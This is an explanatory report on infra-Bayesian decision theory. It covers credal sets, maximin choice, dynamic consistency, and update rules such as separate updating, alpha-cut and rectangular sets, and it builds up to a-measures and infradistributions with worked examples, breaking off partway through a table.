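# Infra-Bayesian updating and decision theory

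## Sets of probabilities, worst-case choice and the need for an update rule

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and choice for agents that cannot describe their world exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent holds a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be and picks the plan with the highest expected value. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of distributions without assigning probabilities to them. It rates each plan by its lowest expected value across the set and picks the plan with the highest rating.

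Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, and Alexander Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, published the theory in August 2020 as a series of long posts on the AI Alignment Forum. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing the posts and filling in the proofs.

Much of the theory concerns how to revise a belief after an observation. Bayes' rule does this for a single distribution, but its obvious extension to a set of distributions can make an agent abandon a good plan it had already made. Much of the unfamiliar mathematics in the 2020 posts is meant to fix this problem.

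### Conditioning a single distribution

A box holds two coins, one fair and one biased to land heads nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it, so before the toss there are four cases: fair coin and heads (probability 0.25), fair coin and tails (0.25), biased coin and heads (0.45), and biased coin and tails (0.05).

The coin lands heads. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent first removes the two cases with tails, which leaves 0.25 and 0.45. These add up to 0.70, so the agent then divides each by 0.70 and gets about 0.36 for the fair coin and 0.64 for the biased one. The division does not affect any decision, because it multiplies the value of every remaining option by the same positive number and so keeps their order the same. With several distributions, each would need its own divisor, and the division causes problems.

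### Worlds outside the hypothesis class

The example works because the agent's two hypotheses cover everything that could be in the box. Learning theorists call a setting realizable when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and they say that a prior has a grain of truth when it gives the true environment some probability above zero, however small. Under that condition there are strong guarantees. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, cites the merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins: if the agent keeps to one course of behaviour, its forecasts eventually match the true probabilities of what it will see. (It may stay wrong for ever about what it would have seen had it behaved otherwise.)

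The guarantee no longer holds when the prior gives the true environment probability zero. Gelb gives the example of an agent who believes that a sequence of flips comes from a coin of fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Such an agent forecasts by Laplace's rule of succession: after *s* heads in *n* flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the flips in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, the forecast settles at one half, which is crude but tolerable. If they instead come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the forecast never settles. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are all tails. By the end of that run it gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 65%, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. The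 agent favours the wrong outcome at the start of each new run, and it takes longer to recover each time.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that no list of hypotheses is rich enough to avoid this. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must be computationally simpler than the agent. The real world contains the agent, along with other things at least as complicated, so it cannot be on the list. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity. It also rules out two agents who each hold a perfect model of the other. According to Kosoy, a Bayesian agent is likely to run into trouble because all its hypotheses have low computational complexity, which makes it falsely certain that the world does too.

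A reader of Gelb's post objected that learning does not require simulation. Suppose a hidden function on graphs returns either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points or the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell them apart with one question, by asking for the value on a graph in which every point connects to every other. The first function returns the number of points and the second returns one. The objection is sound, and a reply under the post accepts it but argues that it doesn't help much, because outside contrived cases nobody knows how to write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right, and the 2020 theory needs only this weaker claim. An agent in the world then normally faces non-realizability,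 meaning that its hypotheses do not include the true environment.

### Credal sets and the worst case

Kosoy and Appel respond by letting a hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is zero. It knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits, which might follow a pattern that no computer could produce. The corresponding infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certainly zero. An agent can learn and exploit such a regularity without modeling the rest of the world.

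Filan asked why the agent shouldn't average over the set and carry on as a Bayesian. Kosoy answered that any average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite forecasts about the odd bits too. If the agent can compute with that distribution, its forecasts have limited complexity and the agent is again falsely certain about those bits, so it has to keep the whole set. This kind of uncertainty, over possibilities to which the agent assigns no probabilities, is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

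A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that whenever two distributions belong to the set, every weighted mixture of them does as well; closed means that the set includes its own boundary. With only two outcomes a credal set is just an interval. Kosoy's example is a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45; let it be the probability of rain. The lower expectation of a function *f* is its smallest expected value over the set:

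E_C[*f*] = min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*f*]

A ticket that pays 1 if it rains has a lower expectation of 0.3. A ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry has a lower expectation of 0.55, because the credal set allows a probability of rain as high as 0.45. Someone who holds both tickets receives 1 whatever happens, so the pair has a lower expectation of 1, which is more than the sum of the separate lower expectations, 0.3 + 0.55 = 0.85. The pair's expectation would equal the sum if there were only one distribution. A hedge can therefore be worth more than the sum of its parts under a credal set, and an agent who judges by lower expectation will often want to hedge.

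Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the highest lower expectation. The minimum is taken over expected values, not single outcomes. Offered either the rain ticket or a sure payment of 0.25, a maximin agent takes the ticket, because its lower expectation is 0.3. An agent that looked only at the worst outcome would refuse the ticket, since it may pay nothing, and would guard against disasters however unlikely they were. If the credal set holds just one distribution, maximin is the same as ordinary maximisation of expected value. The original posts describe an adversary called "Murphy", who picks the worst member of the set after seeing the agent's plan. Murphy only personifies the "min" in the formula, and the theory doesn't require anyone to believe that the world is hostile.

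Gelb illustrates the rule with two bettors, Bob and Ingrid. Each of two yes-no questions has a one-half probability that the answer is yes. Omega, a powerful predictor, knows the answers, foresees how the bettor will respond and chooses which question to ask. A correct bet earns $1.10, a wrong one costs $1, and the bettor may decline. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his response has no influence on the true answer. He calculates an expected gain of 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or five cents, and bets. But if the questions are independent, he would be right about both only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time Omega can ask one he will get wrong, so his true average is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

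Ingrid's credal set contains every joint distribution over answers and questions asked that Bob might have adopted. For any pattern of bets she considers, there is a distribution in the set under which Omega asks the question she would get wrong, so the lower expectation of betting is negative. Declining is worth zero, so she declines. The only way out Gelb allows Bob is to suppose that his bet affects the answer, which Gelb regards as an odd causal belief to have to adopt.

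Maximin is one of several rules for choosing with a set of probabilities. Bradley discusses two others in a thesis on scientific uncertainty and decision. Under the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility, an option is acceptable if it is best according to at least one distribution in the set. The statistician Peter Walley favoured a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some single rival is better according to every distribution. Both rules may leave several acceptable options. Kosoy and Appel favour maximin because it guarantees that, if the true environment lies in the set, the agent's expected value is at least the lower expectation of its plan. The expected value is usually higher, since the world is seldom as bad as the set allows.

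### Earlier work, and two sets of conventions

Most of these ideas predate 2020. The philosopher Anna Mahtani traces the representation of belief by ranges of probability through Walley (1991) and Levi (1974) back to Keynes in 1921. The term "credal set" is Levi's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a credal set as a "credal committee", in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the whole committee is the believer. Levi argued that a clear-headed person may judge a definite number to be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence, and he did not regard belief of this kind as a failure to make up one's mind (quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

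The decision rule comes from economics. In *Maxmin expected utility*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) identified which preferences among acts fit the rule. The classical independence axiom requires that mixing two acts with any third act leave their order unchanged. They weakened it to apply only when the third act pays the same in every state. Preferences that satisfy this weaker axiom and the other usual axioms rank acts by their worst-case expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. The weaker axiom leaves room for hedging because mixing in the dry ticket can offset the risk in the rain ticket, which mixing in a constant act cannot do.

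Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel took imprecise probability, generalised it, and applied it to the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts repeatedly in an unknown environment and learns from the results. "Our main novelty is creating this connection," she said. The update rule in the 2020 posts is less novel, because Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent one in 1993, stated in terms of preferences.

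In a note on their 2020 introduction, Kosoy and Appel now recommend that beginners read Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. The note says that the 2020 series uses obsolete notation but still contains results found nowhere else. The 2020 posts mostly use rewards, which the agent wants to be high, so the worst case is a minimum over the set. Gelb uses losses, which the agent wants to be low, so the worst case is a maximum and maximin becomes minimax. Because of this change, some of the newer terms begin with "supra", such as the supracontributions in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later part of the sequence. When values lie between 0 and 1, reward is one minus loss, and the lowest expected reward is one minus the highest expected loss. The agent picks the same plans under either convention. This report uses rewards from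 here on.

### Policies and dynamic consistency

So far the agent has made a single choice, but in reinforcement learning it alternates between acting and observing. A history is the sequence of actions and observations up to some moment. A policy assigns an action to every history that could arise under it. An environment determines the probabilities of the next observation, given a history and the agent's latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine a probability for every history, and hence an expected value. Maximin selects the policy whose expected value is highest when each policy is evaluated in the environment least favourable to it.

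Policies in the 2020 posts are deterministic. An agent that wants to randomise uses a random number generator in the environment. Diffractor and Vanessa prefer this because a real generator may be biased, or someone else may be able to inspect it, and a theory that gives the agent a private source of perfect randomness cannot represent those cases.

As Kosoy says, an agent could in principle compute its best policy at the outset and then follow it without revising its beliefs. But with two possible observations at each step, a plan for just twenty steps has to cover more than a million sequences of observations. A Bayesian agent can instead update on what it observes and plan only for the histories that are still possible. Updating would help an infra-Bayesian agent in the same way, provided that its choices after updating are the ones the full plan would have prescribed.

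That proviso is dynamic consistency, the first on Diffractor and Vanessa's list of requirements for their theory. It concerns two policies that differ only in what they prescribe after a certain history *h*. If the agent prefers the first policy after updating on *h*, it must also prefer that policy from the start.

Bayes' rule meets the requirement, and a line of algebra shows why. Write *P*(*h*) for the probability that *h* occurs, *V*(π | *h*) for the expected value of policy π given that it does, and *R* for the contribution from all the cases in which it does not. The value of π from the start is

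*V*(π) = *P*(*h*) · *V*(π | *h*) + *R*

The two policies agree everywhere except after *h*, so *P*(*h*) and *R* are the same for both. Therefore, if *P*(*h*) is above zero, the policy with the higher value given *h* also has the higher value overall.

In a theory of learning, an agent has a practical reason to care what its earlier self would have preferred. The theory's guarantees concern expected performance as judged from the start, and an agent that departs from its initial plan can lose them. Some philosophers reject the authority of old plans, which is as hard to justify under Bayes' rule as under any other update rule.

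The algebra fails for a set of environments because *P*(*h*) and *R* differ from one member to another and the minimum applies to the whole sum. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the best policy at the outset is often a hedge, which accepts a little less in one branch to avoid doing too badly in another. An agent that conditions each distribution separately discards the branches that did not occur and so loses its reason for hedging, and it may then prefer a different action. Kosoy and Appel instead keep both quantities that conditioning discards, with *P*(*h*) as a scale factor on each distribution and *R* as a constant added to its expected value.

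## Updating each distribution separately, and the choices it reverses

Separate updating, which economists call full Bayesian updating, removes only the distributions that gave the observation probability zero and conditions each of the others on it. A small game from the 2020 introduction to infra-Bayesianism shows how a maximin agent that updates this way can abandon its best plan.

### The coin game

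Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to the agent, which says "heads" or "tails" and receives a reward. The agent considers two environments possible and assigns no probabilities to them. In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the face the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows heads, the agent earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin shows tails, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says.

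A deterministic policy gives one answer for each face of the coin, so there are four such policies. Each face has probability one half, so a policy's value in an environment is the average of its two rewards. For example, matching the coin in REVERSE HEADS has value 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Policy | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
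| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is always to say "tails", which guarantees 0.5. (A credal set also contains the mixtures of the two environments, but these don't change the last column, because the value of a mixture lies between the other two.)

If the coin lands heads, separate updating keeps both environments, because each gave heads a probability of one half. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Each answer has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent is indifferent. But if it says "heads", it is following the policy of matching the coin, which guaranteed only 0.25 before the flip.

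The agent no longer accounts for the cases in which the coin lands tails. If it says "tails" in those cases, they contribute 0.5 to its expected value in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Because it has less value from tails in REVERSE HEADS, it needs the extra reward on heads there, and so has a reason to say "tails" on heads even though this earns nothing in COPY. Separate updating removes that reason by deleting both contributions, which the infra-Bayesian update would keep.

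An indifferent agent could break the tie in favour of its old plan, but a reader of the 2020 introduction proposed a variant with no tie. In this variant, saying "heads" when the coin lands heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. After the coin lands heads, "heads" has a lower expectation of 0.1 and "tails" has 0, so an agent that updates each distribution separately strictly prefers "heads". From the start, however, matching the coin guarantees only 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, while always saying "tails" guarantees 0.5. The reader took the example as a reason to trust the later judgement over the earlier plan.

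Separate updating reverses the better plan for every reward *x* between 0 and 0.5, not only for 0.1. Matching guarantees 0.5*x* + 0.25 (for *x* up to 1), which exceeds 0.5 only when *x* is above 0.5, but separate updating switches to "heads" whenever *x* is above 0.

An agent that foresees this will prefer not to see the coin. With the coin covered, it has to give the same answer either way, so it says "tails" and is guaranteed 0.5. If it sees the coin in the variant, it will end up matching and is guaranteed only 0.3. Before seeing the coin, it should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.2 to keep it covered.

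### Dilation

Statisticians have a simpler example of harmful information. Someone tosses two coins out of sight. One is fair. The other lands heads with an unknown probability *p*, and the agent's set contains every value of *p* from 0 to 1. The tosses are independent. The agent then hears whether the two coins match. For any given *p*, Bayes' rule yields

P(fair coin heads | match) = ½*p* / (½*p* + ½(1 − *p*)) = *p*

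Before the news that the coins match, every distribution in the set assigned probability one half to the fair coin landing heads. Afterward, these probabilities fill the interval from 0 to 1. News that the coins differ has the same effect, because the conditional probability of heads is then 1 − *p*. This is an example of dilation, where the range of probabilities for an event widens whichever way the observation turns out.

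The result is defensible as a description of belief. Once the agent knows that the coins match, the fair coin shows heads exactly when the other one does, and the agent knows nothing about the other one. The problem arises when the agent has to choose between, say, a ticket that pays 1 if the fair coin shows heads and a sure 0.4. Without the news, it takes the ticket, whose lower expectation is 0.5. After either piece of news, the ticket's lower expectation is 0, and the agent takes the 0.4. It should therefore pay up to 0.1 not to be told. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, due to Ramsey and Good, that free information is worth acquiring before a final decision.

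The agent's two worst cases in this example cannot both be true. The worst case for the ticket is *p* = 0 when the coins match and *p* = 1 when they differ, but *p* has the same value in both branches. If *p* is 0, the fair coin is certain to show heads after a mismatch, which offsets the loss after a match. Whatever the value of *p*, the fair coin's chances of heads after a match and after a mismatch average to one half. Separate updating chooses a new worst case in each branch, as if the other coin's bias could depend on whether the coins match.

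### Dropping the distributions that predicted badly

Separate updating also ignores how well each distribution predicted the evidence. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the agent keeps both and treats them alike afterwards.

Updating each distribution separately does the most harm when the agent starts from complete ignorance. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, describes an investor who is considering a drug based on untested technology and thinks any cure rate from 0 to 1 is possible. A distribution that fixes the cure rate at 0.2 still fixes it at 0.2 after a trial, however many patients recover. If 75 of 100 patients recover, separate updating rules out only cure rates of exactly 0 and 1, so the investor learns practically nothing, a problem philosophers call inertia.

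The obvious remedy is maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability and conditions those. In the drug trial, it leaves the investor certain of a cure rate of 0.75. After a trial with a single patient who recovered, it would leave her certain that the drug always works. Hill regards both reactions to complete ignorance as extreme. His rule attaches a different threshold to each level of confidence, so that 75 cures in 100 might support high confidence in a rate above 0.25 and weaker confidence in a rate above 0.60.

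In alpha-cut updating, the agent picks a number α between 0 and 1 and drops every distribution that assigned the evidence less than α times the highest probability any member of the set assigned it. If α is 0.75 and the highest probability is 0.5, the threshold is 0.375, so the agent drops the distribution that assigned the evidence 0.01. The rule is a compromise between separate updating, which it is close to when α is very small, and maximum likelihood, which it matches when α is 1.

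Alpha-cut does prevent inertia. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, consider an agent who thinks a coin could have any bias. If the agent updates each distribution separately, its probability of heads still ranges from 0 to 1 after 100 heads in a row. With α at 0.75, alpha-cut narrows that range to between 0.75 and 1 after the first head. They first object that this is too fast, since a single head rules out a fair coin and even one with a 70% chance of heads. In their version of the rule, the agent then stops learning, and 199 further heads leave the interval unchanged.

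They also construct a case in which their agent is certain to lose money. After three heads and one tail, the agent puts the probability of heads at 0.736 or more and that of tails at 0.721 or more. It will therefore pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads and 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 on tails, spending 1.2 on a pair that is certain to pay 1.

Some of this comes from how Peden and colleagues set up the rule. Their agent makes separate cuts for heads and tails, each based on the probability of that face on the next toss. An agent that made a single cut, based on the probability each distribution gave to the whole record of tosses, would hold one set of distributions and could not overpay for the pair. It would also keep learning, with a lower bound for heads of about 0.9986 after 200 heads, but it would still reject the fair coin after one toss.

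Peden and colleagues simulated long runs of bets on coins with five different biases. They found no statistically significant difference in earnings between agents that used alpha-cut, which learns faster, and agents that updated each distribution separately. An ordinary Bayesian who initially considered every bias equally likely did as well as both on the milder biases and better on the extreme ones. The agents with sets of distributions gave a bet's best case a weight of three quarters, so the result may not hold for agents that use maximin.

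These rules don't help in the coin game. COPY and REVERSE HEADS both gave heads a probability of one half, so neither environment predicted worse than the other, and neither rule drops either one. The rules don't help with dilation either, because a match had probability one half whatever the bias of the second coin.

Dropping distributions can reverse a choice that separate updating gets right. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 0.5 under one distribution and 0.3 under another. If it stays silent, the agent earns nothing. If it sounds, a risky action earns 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, while a safe action earns 0.4 under both. Evaluated before the agent knows whether the alarm will sound, a plan to take the risky action guarantees 0 and a plan to take the safe action guarantees 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Separate updating still chooses the safe action when the alarm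 sounds. Maximum likelihood and alpha-cut with α = 0.75 both drop the second distribution, so the agent switches to the risky action. Seamus Bradley, who supports alpha-cut, accepts that it can lead to inconsistent choices over time. He suggests, among other replies, that a lower α may reduce the problem.

### When separate updating is safe

In the alarm example, separate updating agreed with the original plan. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) identifies which sets of distributions ensure that the two always agree. The condition, called rectangularity, concerns what happens when the agent splits distributions into parts and recombines them differently.

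Suppose the agent will first learn whether an event *E* occurred. Each distribution in its set then has three parts: the probabilities of *E* and not-*E*, what it predicts if *E* occurs, and what it predicts if *E* does not. Take these parts from different members of the set, say *M*, *P* and *P*′, and combine them:

*M*(*E*) · *P*(· | *E*) + *M*(not *E*) · *P*′(· | not *E*)

The set is rectangular if it contains every such combination, and if the same holds at every later stage when the agent learns something.

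In a rectangular set, the worst case after *E* and the worst case after not-*E* can occur together in one distribution. The value of a plan from the start is then

*V* = min over *M* of [ *M*(*E*) · *L*(*E*) + *M*(not *E*) · *L*(not *E*) ]

where *L*(*E*) is the plan's lower expectation after the agent has updated separately on *E*, and *L*(not *E*) is its lower expectation after the opposite news. A choice that raises *L*(*E*) can never lower *V*, so the agent may plan backwards from the last decision. Epstein and Schneider also proved the converse. If an agent follows maximin at every stage and no possible observation has probability zero, its preferences are dynamically consistent only if its set is rectangular and it updates separately.

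Some beliefs naturally have this form. One of their examples is a quantity that moves up or down by one unit at each step, where the probability of moving up may change from step to step but stays within a fixed interval, say from 0.3 to 0.7. If the probability is unknown but the same at every step, the belief is not rectangular. A ticket that pays 1 if the first two moves go in the same direction shows the difference. If the probability is always *p*, the ticket is worth *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is at least 0.5. If the probability can change depending on the first move, the second move may have only a 0.3 chance of matching it, so the ticket's guaranteed value falls to 0.3.

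Any set can be enlarged until it is rectangular, and Epstein and Schneider propose using the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. In the coin game, this adds two hybrid environments. One follows COPY when the coin lands heads and REVERSE HEADS when it lands tails, and the other follows REVERSE HEADS on heads and COPY on tails.

| Policy | COPY on heads, REVERSE HEADS on tails | REVERSE HEADS on heads, COPY on tails | Guarantee with the original set | Guarantee with the rectangular set |
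|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "tails" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Match the coin | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always "heads" | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Say the opposite | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent is now consistent, because always saying "tails" ties with matching the coin from the start, just as "heads" and "tails" tie after the coin lands heads. But the enlargement does this by lowering the earlier judgement to agree with the later one. Always saying "tails" still earns at least 0.5 on average in both environments the agent thought possible, but the agent now values that policy at only 0.25 because of a hybrid it had no reason to suspect. In the variant with the reward of 0.1, it would choose to match the coin from the start.

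The enlargement has an even worse effect in the dilation example, where the agent becomes consistent by giving up its belief that the fair coin is fair. The enlarged set allows the second coin to have one bias if the coins match and another if they differ, so the probability of heads on the fair coin ranges from 0 to 1 before any news arrives.

Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and, before revealing its color, tells the agent whether it is green. The agent believes that red has probability 1/3 and that blue has between 1/6 and 1/2. At the start, a ticket on "blue or green" has exactly a 2/3 probability of paying and a ticket on "red or green" has at least 1/2, so the agent prefers the first. If it learns that the ball is not green, the lowest probability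 of blue becomes 1/3 and that of red becomes 0.4, so it then prefers the "red or green" ticket. If the ball is green, both tickets pay.

The smallest rectangular set removes the reversal, but it lets the probability of red range from 1/5 to 5/9. The agent has been told that exactly a third of the balls are red. "Blue or green" then guarantees only 4/9, and the agent prefers "red or green" from the start. Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings of this kind, but they regard it as natural in many standard models in economics and finance, where beliefs are already about the next step.

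Rectangularity also depends on the order in which the agent receives information. If the agent first learns whether the ball is red, its original set for the urn is already rectangular and does not need to be enlarged. An agent that does not know what it will learn first therefore cannot rely on having the right set.

### A test for a given problem

The formula for *V* also lets us check a particular problem without examining the whole set. We start with the plan that has the highest lower expectation before any observation. For each possible observation, we update each distribution separately and compute the plan's lower expectation in that branch. We then average these values, weighting them by whichever observation probabilities in the set make the average smallest, and compare the result with the plan's original lower expectation.

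The total can never be higher than the guarantee, because it allows a different worst case in each branch. If the two are equal, separate updating does not lower the guarantee. If the total is lower, separate updating can lower the guarantee by at most the difference. This is because an agent that updates separately picks the action with the best lower expectation in every branch, so the total for its choices is at least as high as the total for the original plan, and its guarantee is at least as high as its own total. When several observations come one after another, the calculation works backwards from the last one.

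For the safe plan in the alarm example, the total is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which equals the guarantee. For always saying "tails" in the coin game, the total is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5, so the agent could lose up to 0.25. A shortfall doesn't prove that the agent will lose anything. To check, one must put the action that separate updating prefers into the full plan and recalculate the guarantee from the start. In the variant of the coin game, the new guarantee is 0.3, a loss of 0.2. For the urn, the total for "blue or green" is 4/9 and the guarantee is 2/3, and switching to "red or green" lowers the guarantee to 1/2.

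## Writing the belief down as measures with an added constant

Kosoy and Appel attach two numbers to each distribution to keep the information that updating each distribution separately would discard. The first is a scale for how probable the distribution made the observation. The second is an offset for the value from cases that did not occur.

### A scale and an offset

Diffractor and Vanessa motivate the scale with the earlier pair of distributions, *A* and *B*, which assigned probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 to the observation. To preserve this difference, the agent applies only the first half of Bayes' rule. It removes the outcomes that the observation excludes but does not divide the remaining weights by their total. The result is a measure, which gives each outcome a non-negative weight, like a probability distribution, except that the weights need not add up to 1. Here the weights from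 *A* add up to 0.5 and those from *B* to 0.01.

Scaling alone doesn't solve the problem. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who summarized the theory, pointed out that the minimum then gives more influence to *B*, the distribution that predicted badly. With rewards between 0 and 1, no option can be worth more than 0.01 under *B*, so *B* is nearly always the worst case. The calculation leaves out the value that *B* assigns to the other 99% of cases.

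Suppose the agent must now choose between two options. Option X earns 1 under *A* and 0.2 under *B*, and option Y earns 0.3 under *A* and 0.8 under *B*. Suppose also that, under either distribution, the agent's plan earns an average of 0.6 when the observation does not occur. Those cases contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the plan's expected value under *A* and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 under *B*.

| What the agent keeps | X under *A* | X under *B* | Y under *A* | Y under *B* | Maximin choice |
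|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned distributions only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Y |
| Scale | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.008 | Y |
| Scale and offset | 0.8 | 0.596 | 0.45 | 0.602 | X |

The last row also gives the expected value of each full plan before the observation, so the agent that keeps both numbers makes the choice its original plan prescribed. The choice between X and Y changes the total by 0.35 if *A* is right, but by only 0.006 if *B* is right, because the observation was unlikely under *B*.

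A measure paired with such a constant is called an affine measure, or a-measure, because "affine" is the mathematical term for a linear function plus a constant. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write it as (λμ, *b*), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is the scale and *b* is the offset. Neither number may be negative. If *f* gives the reward for each history, the value of the a-measure for *f* is

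λE_μ[*f*] + *b*

The agent's belief is a set *H* of a-measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest value in the set:

E_H[*f*] = inf over (λμ, *b*) in *H* of (λE_μ[*f*] + *b*)

The infimum, written "inf", is the greatest lower bound, which equals the minimum when a minimum exists. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

When λ and *b* add up to 1, an a-measure can be read as saying that the agent faces the distribution μ with probability λ and is guaranteed the full reward of 1 with probability *b*. The theory also allows scales above 1, which can't be read as probabilities. Shah suggests thinking of the weights as how much the agent cares about each outcome, which makes sense at any scale.

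### Which sets count as beliefs

Two different sets of a-measures can have the same lower expectation for every reward function. An agent would make the same choices with either, so Kosoy and Appel count them as one belief by enlarging each set as far as possible without changing any lower expectation.

A small example shows what one can add. Let there be two outcomes, rain and dry weather, with a reward of *r* if it rains and *d* if it stays dry, both between 0 and 1. Consider three a-measures:

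| | Weight on rain | Weight on dry | Offset | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M*₁ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3*r* + 0.7*d* |
| *M*₂ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6*r* + 0.4 |
| *M*₃ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2*r* + 0.3*d* + 0.5 |

The value of *M*₃ exceeds that of *M*₁ by 0.5 − 0.1*r* − 0.4*d*, which cannot be negative when *r* and *d* are at most 1. Adding *M*₃ to a set that contains *M*₁ therefore leaves the minimum unchanged, so the set still represents the same belief.

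Adding −0.1 to the weight on rain, −0.4 to the weight on dry weather and 0.5 to the offset turns *M*₁ into *M*₃. These three numbers form a signed affine measure, or sa-measure, which, unlike an a-measure, may have negative weights, provided that its offset is at least as large as their total size (0.5 in this case). For any reward function between 0 and 1, the negative weights can subtract no more than the offset adds, so an sa-measure's value is at least 0, and adding an sa-measure to a member of the set never lowers that member's value. The full theory includes signed measures because no a-measure added to *M*₁ could produce *M*₃, which has less weight on both outcomes.

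A minimal point is a member of the set that does not equal any other member plus a non-zero sa-measure. In the example, *M*₁ and *M*₂ are minimal and *M*₃ is not. Kosoy and Appel prove that every member of a closed set is either a minimal point or a minimal point plus an sa-measure, so the minimal points alone determine every lower expectation. They also require the minimal points to be ordinary a-measures, so for a finite problem one can list a few a-measures without using negative weights. Some minimal points are also unnecessary, since a mixture of two others can't have a lower value than both. Aryal and colleagues store only the corners of the set in their program.

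An infradistribution is a set *H* of sa-measures that meets these conditions:

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Non-empty | *H* ≠ ∅ | The set has at least one member |
| Closed | *H* equals its closure | The set includes its own boundary |
| Convex | *pM* + (1 − *p*)*M*′ is in *H* for all *M*, *M*′ in *H* and 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1 | The set includes all weighted mixtures of its members |
| Upper complete | *M* + *S* is in *H* for every *M* in *H* and every sa-measure *S* | The set includes everything one can add without lowering a value |
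| Positive minimal points | Every minimal point has the form (λμ, *b*) with λ ≥ 0 and *b* ≥ 0 | Negative weights never determine a lower expectation |
| Bounded minimal points | λ ≤ λ_max at every minimal point | The scales have a finite upper limit |
| Normalised | E_H[0] = 0 and E_H[1] = 1 | A reward that is always 0 has value 0, and one that is always 1 has value 1 |

Any non-empty set can be made closed, convex and upper complete without changing its lower expectations. Once sets are in that form, two different infradistributions always give different lower expectations for at least one reward function. The limit on the scales is mainly a convenience, and the most general version of the theory replaces it with a weaker continuity condition.

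Normalisation replaces the rule that probabilities add up to 1. It requires that the smallest offset in the set be 0 and that the smallest value of λ + *b* be 1. The set generated by *M*₁ and *M*₂ satisfies both requirements. The pair of a-measures for *A* and *B* does not, because it gives the constant reward 0 a value of 0.3 and the constant reward 1 a value of 0.604. Subtracting 0.3 from both offsets and then dividing the measures and offsets by 0.304 normalises the pair without changing the order of the agent's options. This correction is impossible only when the two constant rewards have equal value, in which case the agent's guarantee is the same whatever it does.

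Kosoy and Appel later allowed reward functions with any finite bounds, which removes the need for signed measures. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, no fixed offset can always make up for a negative weight, and if they can be arbitrarily negative, even extra positive weight may lower a value. Increasing the offset is then the only change that never lowers a value, so upper completion just means including every a-measure that differs from one already in the set only by having a larger offset.

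### The same belief as a function

The agent can also drop the set and keep only the function *h* that maps each reward function to its lower expectation. For the belief generated by *M*₁ and *M*₂, it is

*h*(*r*, *d*) = min(0.3*r* + 0.7*d*, 0.6*r* + 0.4)

| Rewards (*r*, *d*) | Value under *M*₁ | Value under *M*₂ | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
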